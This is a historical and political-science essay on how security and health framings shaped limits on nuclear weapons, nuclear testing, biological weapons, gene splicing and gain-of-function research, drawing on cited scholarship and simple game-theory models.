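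That August, Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. They warned that a single bomb of a new type, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an essay comparing nuclear weapons with AI, presents the letter as an argument for building the bomb before Hitler did. But Einstein made milder requests in it, asking Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help find money for experiments.

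The letter clearly presented the bomb as a security threat, but at first it led only to a committee and $6,000 for materials. Roosevelt did not approve a full effort until October 1941, more than two years later. A British committee had reported that summer that a uranium bomb was practicable and could affect the outcome of the war. The estimate of what a bomb could do had changed a great deal since 1939, though the security framing had hardly changed. Germany had also conquered France and invaded the Soviet Union by then. The warning probably helped physicists get a hearing, but they did not get a weapons programme until there was evidence that the weapon would work.

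Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the German programme never progressed far. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence of this, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

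This fits the Paris School's view that institutions carry on under their own momentum. By 1945 the project had factories, a budget and more than 100,000 workers, and the threat that had justified it was gone. But the army did not need to invent an enemy, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

### Who asked for international control

Meanwhile, some of the people closest to the project were looking for ways to limit what they were building. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control, to prevent an arms race. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

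Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made a similar case in the same month, in terms an official could use more easily. Their argument for a limit rested on national security. They told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They thought excessive secrecy might itself cause a race with the Soviet Union, so they proposed sharing the science freely, under international inspection, while keeping manufacturing and military details secret.

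Stimson combined the two kinds of argument. He briefed the new president, Harry Truman, on 25 April 1945 (Mian and Pelopidas 2022), and his memo warned that modern civilisation might be completely destroyed. In September he urged Truman to approach Moscow directly, arguing that negotiating with the bomb "ostentatiously on our hip" would only increase Soviet distrust. Stimson, the head of the War Department, was arguing for sharing control of the army's most powerful weapon, and several civilian members of the cabinet opposed him.

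James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support international control for a more practical reason. He had taken a hard line with the Soviets but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, found that having the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 he took a plan for control to Moscow. Under an earlier version by Bush, the United States would have shared information and opened its facilities in strict stages, and given up its bombs at the end. Byrnes's officials had loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

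People therefore supported control for very different reasons, and only some were thinking about humanity. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that support from "realists", who judge policies by their effect on national power, may even be crucial to getting such a scheme adopted. They also mention that the public had just lived through a terrible war, that governments were setting up new international institutions anyway, and that atomic scientists had become famous and formed effective lobbies.

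### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

Byrnes next assigned the task of working out a policy to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their consultants, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the most detailed American plan in March 1946.

The consultants believed inspection alone would not work, because an inspector who finds a uranium plant has to judge what its owner intends to do with it. So under their plan, no country would own such a plant. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium and thorium mines, refine the metal, run the dangerous facilities and supply power stations with material that the consultants wrongly thought nobody could use in weapons. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would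 hand over its bombs and factories in phases and keep making bombs until the authority existed.

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position at the UN. Baruch opened in June by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead." It would be difficult to find a purer appeal on behalf of humanity. The terms were another matter:

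- Members of the Security Council would lose their veto over atomic questions, so the Soviet Union could not block punishment of a violation. Possible punishments included atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything important.
- Private companies would do much of the mining and refining that the consultants had assigned to the UN.

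Zaidi and Dafoe call the second condition a hidden American veto, because the United States could walk away early with little loss. They suggest that Baruch may have wanted the changes in order to reduce the risk of Soviet cheating, to protect private business, or to avoid looking like a messenger for someone else's plan. Only the first of these motives has much to do with presenting the technology as a national-security threat.

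Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative, under which every state would give up atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Making such a weapon would be a crime against humanity, but each government would set the penalties for its own citizens and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed at once and relied on Soviet promises.

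Both governments spoke for humanity, but each proposed that the other take the first serious risk. By the middle of the year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviets had similar aims. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. Neither side slowed its weapons programme during the talks. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

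### What else explains the failure

Sears would say that national securitization won. That accurately describes what happened, but Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Soviet and American interests conflicted all over the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe also treat the episode as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

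The game in which two states decide whether to build an explosive gives some idea of when interests alone would favor an agreement not to build it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a lone builder gets 4 and its rival gets −8. If both build, each gets −4, and if neither builds, each gets 0. Suppose that each round lasts a year and that the United States expects a monopoly for *n* years, followed by a race. Over *T* years it gets 4*n* − 4(*T* − *n*) without an agreement and 0 with one, so it does better with an agreement only if *T* is more than twice *n*.

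Bush and Conant expected rivals to catch up in about four years, which would have made an agreement worthwhile for anyone looking more than eight years ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, and someone who believed him would have had to look more than forty years ahead to find an agreement worthwhile. Two officials who framed the danger the same way could therefore disagree about international control just because they disagreed about how quickly the Soviets would catch up.

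In this game, the Soviet Union would gain from an agreement that both sides kept. But if it stopped its programme and the Americans then abandoned the process halfway, it would get −8 every year. If it continued its programme, it would get −8 only until it had a bomb, and −4 afterwards. A government that distrusted Washington therefore had enough reason to refuse. Hatz cites a similar conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

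A rationalist account leaves out framing altogether. Rabitz, a political scientist, argues that when a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capacities make robust cooperation very hard. These obstacles ease with time, but by then people have come to depend on the technology, which makes ambitious agreements harder again. Much of what happened in 1946 fits this account, since only one side had the bomb and nobody could say how much atomic power would be worth.

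Domestic policy in the United States suggests that the choice of institution does not settle the outcome. In October 1945 supporters of the army introduced a bill in Congress to regulate atomic energy. Scientists campaigned against it, and in 1946 Congress chose a rival bill that set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Its first chairman, Lilienthal, had helped to design international control. But the state still wanted weapons, and the American stockpile passed a hundred bombs while he was chairman.

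### How the bomb became permanent

The failure of 1946 does not explain why nuclear weapons still exist eighty years later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, examines this question. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post by the same author, summarises the argument and gives two reasons.

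People disagreed early on about the threat from nuclear weapons. Scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it. Mian and Pelopidas stress that the people who began nuclear development understood from the start that it could end in catastrophe, and Stimson's memo warned that civilisation might end. But a president could read that warning and still not conclude that his own country had to give up a weapon.

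The other reason is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. People alive now get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's earlier article gives an example. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. Over the eight years that an American president can normally serve, it is less than 8 percent, so each president could reasonably hope to avoid a nuclear war while in office. This conclusion depends heavily on the risk staying constant. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a fifth every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 5 percent.

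Surveys suggest that voters are not making this calculation deliberately. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues reported in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. This is a difficulty for a frame that presents all humanity as the victim, because people may accept that they are in danger and still give priority to unemployment.

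I would use the word "lock-in" cautiously here, because governments have dismantled most of the nuclear weapons they once had. The world's stock fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. The possession of nuclear weapons by a few states has proved much harder to change.

Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, attributes this persistence to a contest between two accepted threats. States present the loss of their deterrent as a threat to their own existence, and appeals on behalf of humanity have to overcome that claim. In later work, Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear states need a stable identity, which makes them unwilling to disarm. This might help explain the reluctance of Britain or France, where the bomb is partly a matter of status, but it is difficult to test separately from ordinary fear of attack.

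### The assumption that there is always more time

Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the problem arises because modern states depend on the belief that history will go on indefinitely, with many sovereign countries competing. Medieval emperors could claim to rule everyone on the grounds that the end of the world was coming. Early modern governments in England and France, by contrast, banned apocalyptic prophecy.

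If that is right, we would expect people who take the possible end of humanity seriously to want to limit sovereignty, and officials who want to keep it to persuade themselves that humanity can live with the bomb. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find examples of both. The Acheson-Lilienthal report spoke of protecting mankind and proposed an authority above states. In 1955 the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning by leading scientists and philosophers, said that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". By contrast, some strategists argued that a country could survive a nuclear war, and Ronald Reagan's administration hoped that missile defences would remove the threat.

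The examples fit the theory, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov chose them to illustrate it, and they acknowledge that the lines they quote from the 1946 report do not refer directly to extinction. A simpler explanation may work just as well. A minister who expects to leave office in four years can ignore a slow danger without holding any view about the future of humanity. Their own article also contains a counterexample. In 1985 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they did not then propose a world authority. Two years later, as the heads of two sovereign states, they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

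### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Sears's ten cases do not include that treaty or the earlier Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which fits his account even less well. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

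Strategists made the case for limiting missile shields, and their arguments were about the rival throughout. If one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and both would have spent a fortune without becoming safer. A shield's owner might also be tempted to strike first, since the shield would then have to stop only the few enemy missiles that survived. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin found it strange that anyone would want to forbid a weapon that saved lives, but within a few years the Soviet government had changed its mind.

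In the game's terms, thinking hard about the rival lowered the estimate of *L*, the value of a lead, because the lead would not last. The result was a limit in the full sense. Two hostile governments accepted restrictions on themselves without first having to be persuaded that humanity's survival mattered more than their own. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* describes how this kind of bargaining became deeply embedded in the superpowers' relationship by the end of the Cold War.

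A defender of Sears has two good replies. First, the treaty restricted missile defences, not the missiles that could end civilisation, and American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s, so by Sears's definition it didn't sufficiently reduce the danger. Second, people opposed missile defence as a local hazard as well as on security grounds. When the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents objected to having them next door, and in 1969 Nixon moved the planned defences away from the cities. Their objections helped make missile defence unpopular in Congress before the negotiators met.

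Still, the omission matters because Sears chose only cases in which someone presented a danger as a threat to humanity. His sample can show how often such appeals succeed, but not whether they succeed more often than appeals to national security, because it includes none of those.

### Does rivalry produce both the frame and the failure?

Rivalry, like military usefulness, could lead officials both to adopt a security frame and to build the weapon, even if the frame had no effect on the decision to build. Sears's own theory partly supports this view, since in it the balance of power helps determine which story leaders believe.

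As a rough check, the dates of the ten cases show that general hostility between great powers predicts the outcomes poorly. All four successes date from the Cold War. States opened the non-proliferation treaty for signature in 1968 and the biological weapons treaty in 1972, scientists published the nuclear winter hypothesis in 1983, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987. Global warming counts as a failure, even though governments negotiated the first climate treaty in 1991 and 1992, when rivalry between the great powers was about as low as it has been since 1945.

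Sears could answer that what matters is rivalry over the particular issue. The superpowers were enemies in 1987 but had no reason to compete over aerosol cans. This is plausible, but we would need to measure that rivalry without relying on whether the states eventually agreed. Two possible measures are a technology's military usefulness and how much a state would lose by giving it up, and both would matter whether or not anyone called the danger a threat to humanity.

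The order of events in the atomic case also supports rivalry as the explanation. Byrnes took a plan with flexible stages to Moscow in December 1945. In February and March 1946 the Canadians exposed a Soviet spy ring, the Soviets missed a deadline for withdrawing from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Baruch took up his post in March, and by June, after relations had worsened, the American terms were much harsher. Baruch's own character and politics may have made them harsher than they had to be. If Acheson or Lilienthal had gone to the UN instead, the Soviets would have received a fairer offer, but Stalin would probably still have wanted a bomb.

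## Nuclear testing and biology: the same technology under two frames

We can test the effect of framing better with a single technology that people have described in two ways, because its military value stays roughly the same while the description changes. Missiles and aerosol cans differ in so many ways that we can't learn much about framing by comparing them.

Nuclear testing and biology both let us compare the two frames on the same technology. Neither is a controlled experiment, because scientists may discover something that makes a weapon more useful while the framing is changing. It therefore helps to look at what governments agreed to as well as whether they agreed. If a health frame led to a rule, we would expect the rule to protect people from harm, but it might not restrict the weapon itself.

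### Strontium in the milk

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Its fallout forced Marshall Islanders from their homes and poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the disaster strengthened the movement against testing, and the following year the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union began to discuss a ban.

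Most people lived far from any test site, but fallout still reached their children through milk. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. Wind carried it across continents, rain washed it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk built some of the strontium into their bones and teeth.

The Atomic Energy Commission built the American bombs and was also responsible for studying their fallout and judging how much harm they did. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) recount that in the 1950s it was asking how many weapons the country could detonate. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, argued publicly in 1957 that the risk from fallout was tiny compared with the risk of falling behind in the arms race. Libby's critics discussed the same explosions but started with the danger to children.

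In December 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting baby teeth, which take up strontium around the time of birth and keep it. The survey continued until 1970, and its first results appeared in *Science* in November 1961, according to WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey*. These results showed that strontium levels had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s.

People often credit the survey with more than it could have done. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that these findings led to the 1963 test-ban treaty. But children usually start to lose their teeth at about six, so the researchers could hardly have had that figure before the end of the decade. The Missouri Encyclopedia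 suggests that the survey probably contributed to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing, which it dates to 1959. But American tests had stopped at the end of October 1958, before the survey began.

The survey still had some influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* describes how Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The survey was part of a larger campaign. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest.

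A health warning had less effect without a public campaign. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. In 1961 he appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians, and the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year.

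### What happened to the tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests by eight countries, year by year. The table combines the tally's annual figures for the three original signatories with the number of tests each conducted above ground, under water or in space (215 American, 219 Soviet and 21 British).

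| Years | Atmosphere, water or space | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 455 | 136 |
| 1964 onwards | 0 | 1,199 |

The three states carried out twice as many tests after 1963 as they had before. The United States averaged about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The treaty also did not stop the arsenals from growing. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

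The treaty reduced children's exposure to fallout, as parents in St. Louis had wanted. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in four years. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so most of the drop must have come from less fresh fallout. France and China, which had not signed, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but they tested far less than the superpowers had.

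The treaty may have had a modest effect on the weapons too. The totals in the encyclopedia entry *List of nuclear weapons tests* imply an average yield of about one megaton for atmospheric explosions and about 67 kilotons for underground ones. Very large bombs were hard to test underground, so the treaty made them harder to develop. But the superpowers were losing interest in them anyway, because more accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads.

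The treaty limited the public's exposure to fallout much more than it limited the weapons, as we would expect if a health frame had shaped it.

### Why the treaty came when it did

Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty in a broadcast on 26 July 1963. He hoped it would reduce tension with the Soviet Union, free people from the dangers of fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and leave the United States safer than unlimited testing would. Only the second is about health, though it inspired the most memorable passage of the speech, about children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood." According to PeaceVoice, the uproar over children clearly influenced Kennedy, but he was already seeking a ban.

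The timing suggests that security mattered more than health. People had worried about fallout since 1954, and eight years of negotiation had produced no test ban treaty. Then in October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the crisis with speeding up the talks, and negotiators finished the text nine months later. But 1962 was also the busiest year of testing in history, with 178 explosions, so the public also had new reasons to worry about fallout.

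Proposals to leave underground tests out of a ban predate the missile crisis, so the crisis doesn't explain why the treaty left them out. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the Americans and British offered a treaty that exempted underground tests in August 1962, two months before the crisis. One explanation is health, because underground tests release much less fallout. Another is that underground tests were hard to verify, because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, which the Soviets regarded as spying. The two sides discussed whether to allow seven inspections a year or three, but didn't agree.

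A state could detect another country's atmospheric test from outside its borders, partly by collecting the fallout. This fallout frightened parents, but it also made cheating easy to notice. Concerns about health and verification were therefore both reasons for the same treaty, and one can't tell from its text which mattered more.

Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to get the treaty through the Senate. They asked for a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The health campaign had helped to win a limit on testing, but Kennedy secured the treaty's approval partly by promising to continue weapons development.

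Once tests moved underground and out of sight, campaigners found it harder to interest the public, although the explosions still contaminated the ground. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete ban in 1977 and made progress on a draft, but disagreed over verification. The talks stopped when Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter. The Soviet Union last tested a weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, as their rivalry was ending and without any new evidence about contaminated milk.

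### Nixon's decision on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up the biological weapons that the United States had been developing since the Second World War. He promised to destroy the stocks and confine research to defence, and a few months later he extended the decision to toxins. He explained publicly that the weapons had unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable consequences, and might cause worldwide epidemics and harm the health of future generations.

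That statement came out of a National Security Council review that lasted more than six months and included the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Anyone who read only the statement might count the decision as a victory for a health frame. According to the National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, officials felt an urgent need to answer growing criticism of the programme, fuelled by the Vietnam War. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and one of the main critics, sent studies of the weapons' "high risk and limited utility" to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, a former colleague.

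The mention of risk in that phrase could belong to a health frame, but the rest is a military judgment. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather, and may infect the army that uses them. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying in private that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so he did not need germs as a deterrent. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability, but the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, did not think it worth having.

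Critics also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon. In the game between two states, a government builds when *g* + *L* exceeds *h*, that is, when the ordinary benefits and the value of a lead together outweigh the harm. If building a weapon also makes it easier for other countries to acquire one, and this harms the state that went first by *s*, that state should build only if *g* + *L* exceeds *h* + *s*. A superpower with a nuclear arsenal gains little from another deterrent, so *L* is small, and it has a lot to lose if many weaker states acquire one, so *s* is large. Under those conditions, a purely selfish government would not build the weapon.

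There were diplomatic reasons too. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a letter to Kissinger from Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations. Yost warned that the American delegation would be in considerable difficulty if its position remained unsettled, and he hoped the government would seek to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using such weapons.

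The decision is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that security framing leads to building the technology. Security officials controlled the issue, discussed it largely in terms of military value, and recommended a limit. Defenders of the claim can reply that scientists and protesters forced the review, and that the same establishment had already been building the weapons for more than twenty years. Both points are fair, but public alarm about nuclear weapons was at least as strong, and no president gave those up, the difference being that Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons were useful.

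### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Nixon presented it as a security measure when he sent it to the Senate that August. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012) reports that he said it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community." The convention took effect in 1975. One account of Sears's comparison of warnings about humanity's survival describes it as a success.

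The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, describes a covert programme that outsiders discovered only between 1989 and 1992. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes presented as civilian. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

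The convention had no inspectors, which made cheating attractive. In the repeated version of the game, a state that breaks an agreement gains 4 in that round, and after its rival finds out, it loses 4 in every later round. States are more likely to keep the agreement if a rival always notices cheating at once. If the rival instead notices with probability *p* each year, and a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, cheating is worthwhile when *p* is less than (1 − *d*)/*d*. For a fairly patient government, with *d* equal to 0.9, the chance of discovery must be below about 11 percent a year. The Soviet programme lasted for well over a decade before a defector exposed it, so its managers may have judged the chance of discovery correctly.

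The numbers explain only why a state that wanted the weapons would cheat, not why the Soviet leaders wanted them. Both superpowers had enormous nuclear arsenals, so Nixon's reasoning ought to have persuaded Moscow too, but the two governments drew opposite conclusions about the technology's value. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, and others ran institutes that depended on the work.

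If the military usefulness of biological weapons were obvious, the superpowers should have agreed about it. Their disagreement is a problem for anyone who thinks that usefulness alone decided the outcome. Institutions and beliefs about the rival evidently affected the estimate, so a frame might have affected it too. Secrecy also protected the Soviet estimate from criticism. Meselson could tell the White House that the weapons were nearly useless, but a Soviet biologist who thought the same had nobody outside the programme to tell.

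### Gene splicing as a laboratory hazard

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to stop certain experiments of this kind until they understood the dangers better. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

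The organisers limited the discussion to whether an altered organism might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. They deliberately left out biological warfare and the genetic modification of human beings. Biologists meeting for a few days could agree on safety cabinets, but probably not on weapons policy.

The participants agreed that scientists should resume experiments with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but should not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, relied on weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. They were a condition of funding, so they didn't bind companies that took no federal money.

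This is close to what Corry calls riskification, because nobody named an enemy and the response was precaution. The limit was real, but NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents. Genentech, the first large company to use the technique, opened in 1976, and American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. Framing the technology as a health hazard had made it respectable enough to spread, which is a good result if it was as safe as it came to seem.

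The safety approach is still in force, and NIH wants to extend it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly fifty-year-old guidelines. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the present rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft would also cover natural agents that cause disease in humans. Institutions would have to give a written assurance that they comply and renew it every four years. Public comments closed on 19 October 2026.

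In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade Soviet leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons. They expanded the secret weapons programme while a few Soviet biologists were attending the meeting at Asilomar. Soviet officials were funding gene splicing for weapons in the mid-1970s, when American officials were regulating it as a laboratory hazard.

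Few cases match the claim about building and limiting more closely, but the countries differed in much more than the frame. Nixon had closed the American weapons programme before Berg's group wrote its letter, so no military customer was waiting for the results. American scientists could also organise a meeting and invite the press. If gene splicing had arrived in 1960, when the army was still making biological weapons, a laboratory-safety frame might not have kept the army away from it.

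Leaving weapons out also meant that the safety rules did not restrict them, and the convention that did had no inspectors. Perhaps Berg and his colleagues could have demanded inspections too, but probably neither superpower would have listened, and they might have lost the agreement they got.

### The al-Qaeda memo

A warning meant for voters or legislators may also reach an enemy. The usual evidence for such a backfire is a memo from a computer that a looter took from al-Qaeda in Kabul in 2001. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Wall Street Journal bought the computer for $1,100 and reported that American officials had confirmed its files were authentic. The first account of the files, *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001), described an organisation that mixed grand plans with office frustrations and called itself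 "the company."

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had taken notice of these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The sentence became public through Alan Cullison's article "Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive", published in The Atlantic in September 2004. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the passage.

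The Combating Terrorism Center considers it possible, but not proven, that the "enemy" was William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

The memo is good evidence that Zawahiri gave this explanation, but weaker evidence that it was true, because he was asking a colleague to support a project and had a reason to suggest that the enemy feared it. George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty in 1998. That was after Cohen's broadcast but before the memo, so the dates don't rule out any of these accounts.

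The programme that followed was small and never produced a usable weapon. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the American invasion of Afghanistan ended it in 2001. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought.

If Zawahiri was telling the truth, the harm came from the specific message that mass murder was cheap and easy. A defence secretary has more reason than most to spread that message, because it supports the case for defence. But a health official who wanted money for hospitals could say much the same thing.

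### Biodefence after 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died. Politicians responded in language that closely fits the Copenhagen School's theory. Pearson's *Bioweapons* quotes the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, calling bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today" and asking for a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project.

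According to Leitenberg, Congress appropriated almost $30 billion within four years to counter the threat of biological weapons. He complains that the government did this with virtually no analysis of the threat. Bain and Cirincione (2006), who summarised his work for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, noted that fewer states had biological weapons programmes than fifteen years earlier, and that no state was known to have helped terrorists get them.

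Some of the money paid for laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2009 that the number of registered high-containment laboratories working with the most closely regulated agents had roughly tripled between 2004 and 2008. It also found that no agency was responsible for tracking all such laboratories or deciding how many the country needed.

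The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was inconclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a biodefence worker, and the country responded by training many more people to do similar work. That may still have been reasonable, because better vaccines and faster diagnosis also help against natural epidemics. But each new laboratory adds some risk of an accident or theft, and the security argument gave Congress little reason to consider that risk.

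This episode fits the part of the claim that links a security frame to building, with two qualifications. First, the United States was building defences, which the convention allows, although a suspicious rival might find it hard to tell defensive research from preparation for an attack. Second, much of the research money went to NIH rather than the Pentagon, so the security frame changed a health agency's work but did not take the subject away from it.

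### Limits on gain-of-function research

NIH money also paid for experiments that alarmed other scientists. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Work that gives a pathogen new abilities is called *gain-of-function research*. Its supporters think it can help predict epidemics and design vaccines, while its critics fear it could start an epidemic. The government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and wrote a broader policy in 2024.

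The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory and others think it spread from animals. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The White House approved that policy on 20 July 2026 to replace the 2024 one, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

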